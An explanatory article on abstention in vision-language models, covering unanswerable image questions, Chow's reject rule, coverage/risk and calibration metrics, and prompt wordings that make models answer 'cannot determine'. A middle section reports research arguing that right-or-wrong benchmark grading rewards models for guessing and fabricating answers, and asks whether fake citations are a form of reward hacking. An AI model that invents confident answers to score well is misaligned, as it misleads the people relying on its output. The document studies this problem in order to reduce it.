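# Getting multimodal models to answer "cannot determine": prompts, output schemas, confidence thresholds and the limits of cloud APIs

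## What abstention means for a model that reads images

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and writes text. People use VLMs to answer questions about photographs, describe scenes to blind users and copy data out of scanned documents. When an image does not show enough to answer a question, many VLMs write a plausible answer anyway. Abstention means that the model, or the software around it, declines to answer because the evidence or the model's confidence is insufficient.

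Suppose an expenses program sends a VLM a photograph of a shop receipt and asks for the date and the total. The strip with the date has been torn off. The total is still there, but the camera moved and blurred it, so it looks like 47.80 but might be 41.80.

The date is unanswerable because the supplied image does not determine it. Neither a stronger model nor a sharper photograph of the same paper would help. The total is in the image, but the model can read it only with low confidence. Whether it should report 47.80 or abstain depends on what a wrong total would cost the business. The two cases can overlap. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste, 2026) also calls a question unanswerable when several competing answers are equally defensible, so a smear that fitted 47.80 and 41.80 equally well would make the total unanswerable too.

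Unanswerable questions don't always produce low confidence, so one threshold can't be relied on to catch both fields. Davis (2021), in *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts*, quotes a 2019 review of vision-and-language systems in which asking "What color is the horse?" about a picture without a horse could yield "brown" with very high confidence. Those systems are long obsolete, but the cause Davis gives is general. If every training example has an answer, the system learns to output an answer every time.

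If the model writes 14 March for the missing date, or 41.80 where the till printed 47.80, it has made an error. If it returns "cannot determine" for the shop's name, which anyone can read, that is over-abstention. A safety refusal is a response to a harmful request, however legible the image. If an employee asks the model to change the total to 97.80 for a false expenses claim, it should decline even if the photograph is perfect.

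Much of the literature uses "abstention" for both kinds of declining. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of work on text models, defines abstention as refusal to answer and includes refusals that protect human values alongside those that stem from the query or from gaps in the model's knowledge. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) gives a text-only example of each. "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" is ambiguous because more than one film has that title. "Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*?" is about a book that does not exist. A request for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock calls for a safety refusal.

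Refusals for missing knowledge and refusals for safety overlap in the model's internal activations as well as in their wording, at least in text models. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared activations in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, plus a refusal-trained variant of each, on 213 matched sets of prompts. Replacing an answerable prompt with one that called for refusal shifted the activations in a similar direction, whether the reason was missing knowledge or safety. At the layer where the two shifts were most alike, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79, where 1 would mean identical directions. Each kind of refusal also had its own specific component. The immediate problem for a developer is the similar wording. "I can't help with that" could mean that the receipt is unreadable or that the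 model judged the request harmful, and a new photograph helps only in the first case.

### Why an image may not settle the question

Davis sorted unanswerable image questions into thirteen categories, ending with gibberish. Later benchmarks (shared test sets for comparing models) added cases that arise from misleading viewpoints, conflicting documents and faulty answer options. Together they give seven main sources of unanswerability:

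- The object is absent. *Semantic Flip* (2026) includes 68 questions about objects that never appear in a recorded video. Asking for the table number on a receipt that has none is the same kind of question.
- The object is hidden or out of frame. Looking at a picnic photograph, Davis asks whether there is lemonade in a plastic pitcher with a lid on it, and what is casting a shadow from beyond the edge of the picture. The torn-off date belongs here, near enough.
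- The image is degraded. Gurari, Li and colleagues (2018), in *VizWiz Grand Challenge*, show a blind user's question, "What type of pills are these?", with a photograph too poor to answer it.
- The perspective misleads. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Knowing*, render pairs of identical objects, such as two chairs, with the camera close to one of them, so that the nearer one looks larger.
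- The question has a false premise. "Which woman is punching the man?" is Davis's example, for the same picnic, where nobody is punching anybody.
- The evidence contradicts itself. Madhusudhan and colleagues attach captions that conflict with a document's contents, or swap its currency. A receipt with items in euros and a caption that gives the same sums in dollars would do.
- The correct option is missing from the list. *Unsolvable Problem Detection* (2024) tests multiple-choice questions of this kind. A form that offers 2024 and 2025 as the only years for a receipt from 2026 creates the same problem.

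These sources overlap, and absence and false premise overlap most. The question "Is there a horse?" can be answered "no" when there is no horse. *From Routing Signals to Selective Review* (2026) separates such questions from those that assume the missing object is present, where the model has to detect the assumption before it can reject it. *PVFH-Bench* (2026) builds its false-premise questions from templates, such as one that asks whether an absent object is to the left or right of a real one. It accepts a reply that the object is not there, that the premise is wrong, or that the model cannot answer because the object is absent.

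Davis would reserve "cannot tell" for hidden details, and thinks it better to deny a false premise and to report a problem with the picture when the photograph is bad. *VB* (Tripathi, 2026) builds a similar distinction into the output format. Next to the label ABSTAIN, the model must give a reason code, for example that something blocks the view, that the evidence is out of frame, or that the scene is too dark or too distant. The codes point to different remedies, such as moving the obstacle or stepping closer. The expenses program would benefit from reason codes too, since the user can photograph a blurred total again but would need to check their bank statement for a torn-off date. *Semantic Flip* has 67 further questions that no photograph can answer, about properties such as smell, temperature and future state.

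Perspective is the exception, because other cues in the picture may still reveal the right answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore record abstention on those questions as a conservative response and do not score it as correct. For occlusion, they treat "Cannot determine" as the correct reply to any question that depends on seeing an object once less than 5% of its visible area remains, though a model can still answer whether the object is visible.

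What is wrong with the evidence also seems to affect how readily a model abstains. Madhusudhan and colleagues found that models abstained when image or text evidence was absent, but tried to reconcile evidence that was degraded or contradictory. They tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen 2.5-32B-VL, which newer models have since overtaken. If the pattern persists, a blurred total is riskier than a missing date because the model is less likely to abstain.

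If a receipt has no date but its total is legible enough to attempt, the model should answer the part that the image supports without rejecting the whole question. *MMOOC* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this partial answerability. It appears to be hard, since on free-form questions 17 of the 18 models tested scored lower on it than on either of the benchmark's other two kinds of distracting but answerable question, those with a misleading premise and those with a general mismatch between image and text. A developer who asks for both fields at once should therefore check that the model still returns the total when the date is missing.

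### From photograph to answer

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. In a common VLM design, an image encoder cuts the photograph into small patches and converts them into lists of numbers in the same form the model uses for text tokens. The model receives the image and the question as one sequence and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A routine called the decoder picks one and adds it to the sequence, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete.

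This cycle doesn't stop when evidence is missing. After the words "The date is", some token always has the highest probability, and it may well be the start of an invented date. If a digit in the total could be a 7 or a 1, the probability may be split between them, but the decoder will still pick a digit.

Most developers use these models through a web API (application programming interface). Their program sends the image and text to the provider's computers and gets text back. The request usually contains a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, which apply before the user's question. It may also contain a schema, a formal description of the fields and values the output must have. The schema is usually written in JSON, a plain-text format for named fields. The schema for the receipt would name a date and a total. If it also permits null or "cannot_determine" as the date, it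 has an escape value, which lets the model abstain within the required format. With an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, the developer can run the same process locally and inspect or alter each step.

Abstention can enter at four points on this path. In the prompt, the developer can ask for "cannot determine" whenever the date is missing, though the model may not comply. In the decoder, constrained decoding can block every token that the schema does not allow, which guarantees the form of the output but does not make the model choose the escape value. In the model itself, further training on unanswerable questions can change the parameters, or weights, while *Dr. No* (2026) uses feature steering, an intervention on the model's internal representations. Finally, application code can discard a total whose confidence is too low and pass the receipt to a clerk, whatever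 the model wrote.

Models need an explicit way to record an abstention. In preliminary analysis for *VisionTrap* (2025), a benchmark of unanswerable visual questions, models often recognized in their reasoning that a question was unanswerable, then gave a confident wrong answer anyway. The benchmark therefore reserves the number 5 as an abstention marker.

Older classifiers posed much the same choice of where to put the check. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) compares three arrangements. A separate filter ahead of the model works with any model and avoids running it on hopeless inputs, but it doesn't take into account where the model goes wrong. A blur detector, for example, would reject the smeared total but accept a sharp photograph of a receipt with no date. A check on the model's output can use the model's confidence, but is only as good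 as that confidence. Building rejection into the model lets training adjust prediction and rejection together, but requires detailed access to the model.

### Origins, 1957 to 2022

The reject option dates back at least to 1957, though surveys often date it to 1970. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, described a reader for printed characters corrupted by poor printing, a problem like that of the blurred total. The design had one channel for each character plus a "rejection channel". *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) states what is now known as Chow's rule, which is to reject whenever the probability of the most likely class is below 1 − λ.

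λ is usually interpreted as the penalty for a rejection, on a scale where an error has a penalty of 1 and a correct answer has none. If the best reading has probability p, the average penalty is 1 − p for answering and λ for rejecting, so the program should answer only when p is at least 1 − λ. If a clerk's check costs a fifth as much as booking a wrong total, λ is 0.2, and the program should accept 47.80 only if that reading has a probability of at least 0.8. The rule is optimal if the probabilities are right, but a model can assign a high probability to a wrong answer, as with the confident "brown" for a horse that was not there.

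Visual question answering, the task of answering free-form questions about images, developed largely without a reject option. Most early datasets assumed that every question had an answer in the image. VizWiz (2018) was an exception. Over four years, blind people had used a phone app to take photographs and record spoken questions about them, and Gurari and colleagues released more than 31,000 of these after removing private material. Ten crowd workers answered each question, with instructions to write "Unsuitable Image" if the photograph was too poor and "Unanswerable" if the image did not contain the answer. About 28% of the questions proved unanswerable, including one asking for an expiration date. That share reflects photographers who could not check their own pictures, so it is not a good estimate for office scans.

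*Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced a text-only counterpart in the same year. Its reading-comprehension test, SQuAD 2.0, includes 53,775 unanswerable questions, which crowd workers wrote so that each paragraph contained a plausible wrong answer. One question asks for the name of a 1937 whaling treaty that the paragraph mentions but doesn't name. The plausible wrong answer is the Bald Eagle Protection Act, which appears a few words later. The systems tested abstained when their estimated probability that a question was unanswerable passed a tuned threshold. The best scored 66.3 on F1, a measure of overlap with the reference answer, against 89.5 for humans and 48.9 for a baseline that always abstained. About half of all wrong answers to the unanswerable questions exactly matched the plausible ones the crowd workers had set up. A return-by date at the foot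 of the torn receipt could mislead a model in the same way, though SQuAD 2.0 provides no evidence about images.

Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Visual Question Answering*, applied the reject option to questions about images. Unlike current VLMs, their models chose from a fixed set of answers. The simplest version abstained when the top answer's probability was too low. The best models were over 70% accurate on a standard dataset, but to keep errors to 1% of the answers they gave, they had to abstain on more than nine questions in ten. Adding a component that used the image, question and answer together to estimate whether each answer was correct raised the share answered from 6.8% to 15.6% in one case, at the same error rate. Whitehead and colleagues studied the models' uncertainty and did not set out to detect unanswerable questions, although some of the questions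 on which their models abstained were ambiguous or unanswerable.

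## How abstention is scored

To find out whether the expenses program abstains at the right times, a developer needs to test it on some receipts with a readable date and some with the date torn off. The developer can then measure how often the model invents a date for the torn receipts and how often it abstains on the readable ones.

Suppose the test has 100 readable receipts and 100 torn ones. On the readable receipts, the model gets 80 dates right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 10. On the torn ones, it abstains on 40 and invents 60 dates. The table compares this model with one that always abstains and one that always answers, assuming that the last gets the same 80 readable dates right, plus half of the 10 on which the first model abstained.

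| Measure | Calculation | Example model | Always abstains | Always answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | questions answered ÷ all questions | 75% | 0% | 100% |
| Selective risk | wrong answers ÷ questions answered | 46.7% | undefined | 57.5% |
| Abstention precision | abstentions on unanswerable questions ÷ all abstentions | 80% | 50% | undefined |
| Abstention recall, or accuracy on unanswerable questions | abstentions on unanswerable questions ÷ all unanswerable questions | 40% | 100% | 0% |
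| Abstention F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 53.3% | 66.7% | 0% |
| Accuracy on answerable questions | right answers ÷ all answerable questions | 80% | 0% | 85% |

A model that always abstains is useless, yet it has perfect recall and a higher F1 than the example model. Its precision is 50% because half of the test questions are unanswerable. Its coverage and its accuracy on answerable questions are both zero. The model that always answers does best on those two measures but has zero recall. A developer therefore has to report two numbers together, either coverage with selective risk or accuracy on answerable questions with accuracy on unanswerable ones.

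Madhusudhan and colleagues report the second pair, along with baselines that always abstain, never abstain or abstain at random. They also adapt the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect behavior and about 0 for random abstention. Their version treats a wrong answer the same way whether or not the question was answerable. The example model would score 0.29. A model that always or never abstains gets no score because the formula would divide by zero.

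Selective risk and abstention precision depend heavily on the mix of questions. If only 100 receipts in 1,000 had a torn date and the example model behaved as before, its selective risk would fall from 46.7% to 17.2%. Its abstention precision would fall from 80% to 31%, because most of its abstentions would be on readable dates. Recall and accuracy on answerable questions would not change. Test sets often contain far more unanswerable questions than an office would see (about 45% in the benchmark by Madhusudhan and colleagues), so a developer should recompute risk and precision for the expected mix.

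### Measuring a confidence score

When application code abstains below a confidence threshold, each threshold gives a coverage and a selective risk. Plotting these pairs gives a risk-coverage curve. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), raising the threshold from 0 to 0.71 cut coverage from 98.7% to 63.7% and risk from 23.6% to 9.4%. At 0.92 the risk was 1.9%, but the system answered only 52 of 300 questions, one of them incorrectly.

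Whitehead and colleagues summarize the curve by the area under it, or by the highest coverage possible at a fixed risk such as 1%. They choose the threshold for that coverage using the test questions themselves. This allows a fair comparison of confidence scores, but a deployed program has to choose its threshold in advance. *Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers* (2023) warns that a threshold chosen for a certain risk doesn't carry over to a different kind of data.

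Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy, without fixing a threshold. Answers are grouped by confidence, and ECE is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. If a model gives 50 answers at 90% confidence and gets 35 right, the gap is 20 points. If it gives another 50 at 60% and gets 30 right, the gap is zero, and the ECE over all 100 answers is 0.10, or 10 points.

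AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking, as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking gives 1 and a useless one gives 0.5. The example model gave 80 right answers and 70 wrong ones, so its AUROC would be the share of the 5,600 possible right-wrong pairs in which the right answer scored higher, again counting ties as half.

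A confidence score can have a good ECE and a bad AUROC, or the reverse. If the example model reported 53.3% confidence in every answer, its ECE would be practically zero, since 80 of its 150 answers are right. But its AUROC would be 0.5, and no threshold could separate the right answers from the wrong ones. If it reported 99% for every right answer and 98% for every wrong one, its AUROC would be 1 and its ECE would be above 0.4. A threshold of 98.5% would then work perfectly, but finding it would require labeled test data. Whitehead and colleagues left out temperature scaling, a popular method of correcting calibration, because it changes the confidence values but not their order, so the risk-coverage curve stays the same.

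### Scores that charge for errors

Two models are hard to compare on coverage and risk when one answers more questions and the other makes fewer mistakes. Whitehead and colleagues proposed a single score, effective reliability, which requires the developer to choose a penalty, c, for wrong answers. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points and an abstention earns 0, and the score is the average over all questions. Their dataset has ten human answers per question, so an answer that only a few people gave earns partial credit, and the penalty applies only when nobody gave it.

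The penalty implies a threshold. Suppose the model's best answer has probability p of being right. Answering earns 1 with probability p and loses c with probability 1 − p, while abstaining earns 0. Answering is therefore better when

p − c(1 − p) > 0, which rearranges to p > c/(1 + c).

When the penalty c is 4, the break-even confidence is 4/5, or 0.8. Chow's rule gave the same threshold for the blurred total. In general, its λ equals 1/(1 + c). Whitehead and colleagues used penalties of 1, 10 and 100, which correspond to thresholds of 0.5, about 0.91 and about 0.99.

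With c at 1, the example model scores (80 − 70)/200, or 0.05. With c at 4, it scores −1, which is worse than the 0 for always abstaining. If it had abstained on the 70 questions it got wrong, it would score 0.40 for any value of c. Every abstention scores 0, whether the date was missing or legible, so evaluators also need to measure accuracy on answerable questions to catch over-abstention.

In *Certainly Uncertain* (2024), Chandu, Li and colleagues proposed confidence-weighted accuracy alongside a benchmark of image questions. They objected that accuracy ignores confidence, that ECE doesn't measure how often the model is right, and that selective risk reduces confidence to a yes-or-no decision. Their metric adds the model's confidence to the score when a response is right and subtracts it when the response is wrong, with half credit for partly right answers. Unlike effective reliability,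 it rewards a correct "I don't know" and penalizes an unnecessary one. To get the confidence, they ask the model whether its own answer is correct and divide the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

Across variants of the tested models, confidence-weighted accuracy rose with accuracy and fell with calibration error, as intended. But it doesn't reward honest confidence. If a response has probability q of being right and the model reports confidence P, the expected score is (2q − 1)P. Whenever q is above one half, this is highest at P = 1, so a model that is right 60% of the time would score best by reporting complete certainty. The metric is usable for comparing models that weren't trained on it, but it would be a poor training target.

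### Does right-or-wrong grading teach models to guess?

Most benchmarks score a wrong answer and an abstention the same, at zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this helps explain why language models still make up answers. Pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, produces some false statements even if the training data contain no errors, because facts such as birthdays follow no pattern. Later training could teach the model to abstain on such questions, but developers choose models and methods by their benchmark scores, which reward guessing. A guessed birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, and "I don't know" has none. Because wrong answers carry no penalty, c in the break-even formula is 0, and so is the threshold.

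"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten popular benchmarks and finds that nine grade answers as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a rubric that may rate "I don't know" below a passable answer containing made-up facts.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the paper for general readers, gives an example from SimpleQA, a text-only test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. o4-mini scores higher on accuracy despite making almost three times as many errors. If a correct answer earns 1 point and an abstention earns 0, any penalty above about 0.04 points per error reverses the order. At a penalty of 1 point, both models score below zero, so a model that always abstained would score higher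 than either.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question. The prompt would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. This is the break-even formula solved for the penalty. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, 0.75 gives 3 (the 2025 paper prints 2 by mistake) and 0.9 gives 9. School exams, such as earlier versions of the American SAT, have long penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues go further by arguing that the model should be told the penalty and that established benchmarks should adopt it, since separate tests for hallucination attract little attention.

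*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the paper, calls these "open rubrics". It also tests a simple safeguard against wrong answers. Four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered each of 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice and abstained if they judged their two answers inconsistent. The safeguard reduced the number of both wrong and right answers in every model, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

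The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show how much guessing is due to grading. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both a lack of knowledge and the incentive to guess as causes but don't separate their effects empirically. Better scoring would not help a model that can't detect when it lacks the evidence.

Stating the penalty may not be enough either. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised the stated penalty for errors on three sets of exam-style questions, mostly or entirely text. The models' stated confidence stayed about the same and was still useful for ranking their answers, but they failed to abstain even when that confidence was low enough to make abstaining the better choice under the penalty. This is evidence against open rubrics as a quick fix, but it doesn't refute the argument about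 incentives, since a model whose developers had selected it for accuracy might be expected to behave this way. The result may not apply to images, where Madhusudhan and colleagues got many more abstentions with a prompt that spelled out consequences for wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues concede that the categories of right, wrong and "I don't know" leave out hedged answers and differences between small and large errors. Long answers are especially hard to score. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tried to extend such scoring to individual claims and found that replacing one claim with an "I don't know" marker often left the response incoherent. Receipts are easier to score because each field can have its own score.

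The argument also assumes that an abstention never counts as correct. Right-or-wrong grading can reward abstention if a test includes unanswerable questions and marks abstaining as the right response to them. If a model estimates a 90% chance that a date is missing, abstaining is more likely to be marked correct than guessing. The model still has an incentive to guess the blurred total, because the total is on the receipt and has a right answer. An image benchmark that adds unanswerable questions therefore still needs a penalty for errors or credit for abstaining to discourage guesses about details that are present but hard to read.

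### Recognizing an abstention in free text

To calculate any of these scores, the tester must know which responses are abstentions. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* sorts responses into correct, incorrect and "not attempted", but a model can decline to answer in many ways, and software has to recognize them.

String matching is the cheapest method. Madhusudhan and colleagues search each response for any of a long list of phrases, ignoring capitalization. Such a search would count "the top of the receipt has been torn away" as an invented answer if it contained no listed phrase. It could also count "I can't determine the date from the header, but the footer shows 14 March" as an abstention, although the model found the date.

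A second language model can act as a judge, classifying responses by their meaning. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) used the small open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B for this in *AbstentionBench*, a text-only benchmark. They compared three judges with human labels on 300 responses, half of which they kept for the final test. All three were right 88% or 89% of the time, but they made different mistakes. The small judge found 83% of the real abstentions, and 14% of the responses it flagged were not abstentions. GPT-4o found 77%, and 4% of its flags were wrong. If a model really abstained on 40 of 100 torn receipts and these rates held, GPT-4o would find about 31 of the abstentions. The small judge would find about 33 and add about 5 false ones, so its total would be closer to 40 partly because the false abstentions offset some of the missed ones.

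The judge's instructions matter as much as its accuracy. Kirichenko and colleagues count a response as an abstention if it expresses enough uncertainty or answers only part of the question. "The date is probably 14 March, but the print is unclear" might therefore count as an abstention, even though an expenses program would record the date. Their prompt also accepts "I'm sorry but I cannot assist you with that" as an abstention when a question has a false premise, and many safety refusals use similar wording. Their benchmark leaves out safety questions, but a developer who reused the prompt on real traffic could end up counting safety refusals as abstentions. The prompt also includes a label for whether the model should have abstained, with a warning that the label may be wrong. Seeing the label could bias the judge toward finding the expected behavior.

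Chandu and colleagues use a judge in two stages. The judge first checks whether the response or the reference answer amounts to "I don't know" and rewrites any that does in that standard form. If either is an abstention, the response earns credit only if both are. Otherwise, the judge grades the response in the usual way. This method handles varied wording, but a mistake in the first stage can cause a correct abstention to be marked wrong.

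Requiring a fixed format makes abstentions easier to detect, but testers must then decide how to score responses that break the format. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* counted its three unreadable responses as abstentions. Three responses out of 300 have little effect, but under this rule a model that often produced broken output would appear cautious. Testers can avoid this by counting format failures separately and recording an abstention only when the output contains the agreed escape value.

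## Prompts that ask the model to abstain

Changing the prompt is the easiest way to get a model to abstain more often, and it works through any API. Developers use eight main kinds of instruction, shown here with example wording for the expenses program.

| Instruction | Example for the receipt | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | "You may say that you don't know." | Makes abstention an acceptable reply |
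| Fixed phrase | "In that case, write only CANNOT DETERMINE." | Makes abstentions easy for software to recognize |
| Conditions | "Abstain if the date is missing, cut off or illegible." | Defines when to abstain |
| Penalty | "A right total earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 4." | Implies a threshold, which the model has to work out |
| Confidence target | "Give the total only if you are more than 80% sure." | States the threshold directly |
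| Evidence check | "First say where the date is and whether you can read it." | Puts the evidence before the answer |
| Worked examples | A torn receipt with the reply CANNOT DETERMINE | Shows the behavior instead of describing it |
| Review | A second call: "Does the photograph support 14 March?" | Allows a later step to overrule the first answer |

Published prompts usually combine several of these, which makes it hard to tell which instruction made the difference.

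### Permission, conditions and a fixed phrase

A single sentence in a prompt can give a model permission to abstain. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), a text-only study, includes a prompt that lets the model write "I don't know" in a set format if it doesn't know the answer to a math problem. The model has to judge what counts as not knowing.

*Dr. No* uses a more specific prompt as a baseline for its steering method. The prompt gives three reasons to abstain: "a key object is missing", the question is incoherent, or the answer requires knowledge that isn't in the image. In any of these cases, the model "must respond with exactly: 'unanswerable'".

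*Dr. No* tried this prompt on UNK-VQA, a set of multiple-choice image questions that already had "Unanswerable" among the options. The models could therefore already abstain, and the prompt added conditions and emphasis. LLaVA 1.6, an older open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, rose from 33.2% to 93.8% accuracy on unanswerable questions but fell from 37.5% to 6.1% on answerable ones. Qwen3.5-2B, which is newer and smaller, changed little, going from 12.6% to 16.4% on unanswerable questions and from 43.4% to 43.0% on answerable ones.

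The same prompt did better on the benchmark from *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, which pairs solvable questions with unsolvable versions and gives credit only when a model handles both correctly. LLaVA's average score rose from 38.4% to 46.8%. Qwen3.5-2B improved on all three types of question, with the largest gain (from 41.4% to 55.6%) where the answer options didn't fit the question. A developer can't predict the effect of such a prompt from someone else's model or test set.

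Small changes in wording can also affect accuracy. When *Dr. No* changed LLaVA's abstention option from "Unanswerable" to "The image does not provide enough information", accuracy on unanswerable questions rose from 33.2% to 46.1%, and accuracy on answerable ones fell from 37.5% to 32.9%. The harmonic mean reported for the new wording doesn't match those two accuracies, so at least one of the figures is wrong. A third version, "No listed answer is supported by the image", made almost no difference.

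### Stronger wording on images

In April 2026, Madhusudhan and colleagues published a much larger test of abstention prompts on images. Their benchmark, MM-AQA, has 2,079 questions from two older benchmarks. Of these, 553 are science, engineering and medicine questions from MMMU, a set of college-level exam questions with figures. The other 1,526 come from MMLongBench-Doc and are about long documents.

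The team created the unanswerable questions using 22 kinds of alteration. They cropped, masked or blurred figures, rewrote questions to ask for things the figure didn't show, hid document pages, altered numbers and added contradictory captions. Two VLMs screened the results, and human annotators confirmed 98% of a sample of the unanswerable questions. The team discarded altered questions that both VLMs answered with a justification. Some of those may have been unanswerable questions that models are especially prone to answer, so the benchmark could be easier than real use.

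Each model answered under three conditions: directly with a brief explanation, with an added confidence score from 1 to 5, or after step-by-step reasoning. In each condition, the prompt either used the "standard" wording, which doesn't mention abstaining, or added a strong abstention clause. The strong clause includes a warning that any wrong answer "can have extreme negative impacts" and that the developer "will be imprisoned and fined" for mistakes. It also includes an instruction to answer "only if you are super confident" and otherwise "just say 'I Don't Know'".

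The table shows percent accuracy on answerable questions, then on unanswerable ones. It omits the confidence condition, in which software counted any score of 3 or less as an abstention, because that condition combines prompting with a threshold. One sentence in the paper defines a "false negative" as an abstention on an unanswerable question, but the paper's formulas use the term for abstentions on answerable ones. The calculations below follow the formulas.

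| Prompt or system | Sonnet 4.5, MMMU | Sonnet 4.5, documents | GPT-5, MMMU | GPT-5, documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard clause | 60.7 / 1.2 | 67.3 / 17.0 | 68.3 / 4.9 | 62.9 / 2.0 |
| Standard clause, step by step | 68.0 / 1.6 | 67.8 / 15.7 | 64.1 / 4.8 | 62.4 / 0.6 |
| Strong clause | 59.7 / 41.7 | 64.6 / 71.2 | 61.8 / 37.2 | 61.2 / 53.5 |
| Strong clause, step by step | 60.7 / 47.6 | 64.1 / 74.7 | 63.0 / 39.8 | 59.9 / 51.4 |
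| Evidence check | 64.3 / 62.8 | 46.4 / 82.8 | not reported | not reported |
| Reviewer, one pass | 38.2 / 82.9 | 46.2 / 85.2 | 53.6 / 61.7 | 55.8 / 69.4 |
| Reviewer, up to three rounds | 39.3 / 77.8 | 46.1 / 83.0 | 59.1 / 45.8 | 60.1 / 48.9 |

With the strong clause, Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained on 41.7% of the unanswerable MMMU questions instead of 1.2%, while its accuracy on answerable ones fell by one percentage point. Judging from the overall abstention rates, it abstained on about 14 of the 300 answerable questions, up from none. Since it gave only 3 fewer right answers, most of those abstentions probably replaced wrong answers.

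GPT-5 improved less, and its performance on answerable MMMU questions fell more. Its abstentions on those questions rose from about 4 to about 33, and it gave about 20 fewer right answers. The third model, the open-weight Qwen 2.5-32B-VL, responded least. Its abstention rate rose from 4.0% to 18.2% on the unanswerable MMMU questions and from 3.6% to 37.9% on the unanswerable document questions.

Besides making a threat, the strong clause grants permission to abstain, supplies a phrase for doing so and sets a confidence target. None of these appears in the standard prompt, so the gains don't show that threats work. A plain sentence of permission might account for much of the improvement, but Madhusudhan and colleagues didn't test one. A developer should try that before adding a threat.

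Step-by-step reasoning alone had almost no effect on abstention. It raised Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on answerable MMMU questions by 7 points, but the model still answered nearly all the unanswerable ones. Adding it to the strong clause raised scores on unanswerable MMMU questions by 6 points for Sonnet 4.5 and 3 points for GPT-5, but lowered GPT-5's score on documents by 2 points. The reasoning prompt includes a warning against "unsupported assumptions" but no instruction to check whether the question can be answered.

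The strong clause worked much better on some alterations than on others. With the clause and step-by-step reasoning, Sonnet 4.5 abstained on 86.4% of document questions with hidden or masked evidence, but on only 37.6% of those with a contradictory caption. On the MMMU subset, it abstained on 78.5% of questions rewritten to ask for something unavailable, 43.3% of those with a blurred, darkened or partly blocked figure, and 26.2% of those with parts of the figure masked or cropped. Each MMMU group had only 48 to 80 questions, so their exact order is uncertain. Madhusudhan and colleagues attribute these differences to how obvious the gap is. A receipt with its top strip torn off can look like a slightly shorter receipt, so it may be closer to the cropped figures than to the hidden pages. If so, the missing date could be at least as risky as the blurred total.

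### Penalties and confidence targets

Most tests of numerical penalties are text-only, and the results are discouraging. *Honesty over Accuracy* used penalties as high as 100 points per error, at which a model should abstain unless it is at least about 99% confident. But *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* found that models often fail to act on what a stated penalty implies.

*I-CALM* (2026) suggests that a reward for abstaining has more influence than a penalty for wrong answers. It gave GPT-5 mini factual questions and announced 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. Of the answers the model gave, 41.8% were wrong. Raising the penalty to 100 points barely changed that figure (42.5%), while raising the reward for abstaining to 40 points cut it to 28.5%. The model wasn't maximizing its score in either case, since with 40 points for abstaining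 and 1 for a right answer, it would have scored highest by never answering. It may have treated the numbers as a hint about what the developer wanted.

Developers should also check that their scoring rule rewards the behavior they want. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) offered text models 4 points for a right answer and deducted at most 2 for a wrong one. Under that rule, guessing raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above one third. One version of the prompt stated only that "ABSTAIN is allowed by the scoring rule". It did not warn that every option might be wrong, though all of them were, so a model could reasonably have guessed on the assumption that one was right.

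With a confidence target, the model doesn't have to do this arithmetic. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four text models 1,000 multiple-choice questions. They told the models to answer only if they were more than T% confident and otherwise to pick an option that meant asking for help. As T rose from 0 to 100, GPT-4o abstained more, but it didn't apply the number literally. At a target of 46%, it abstained about half the time on questions where its confidence was 80%, measured from token probabilities and corrected for calibration. Other models weighted the target differently, so "80% sure" in a prompt doesn't guarantee a threshold of 80%.

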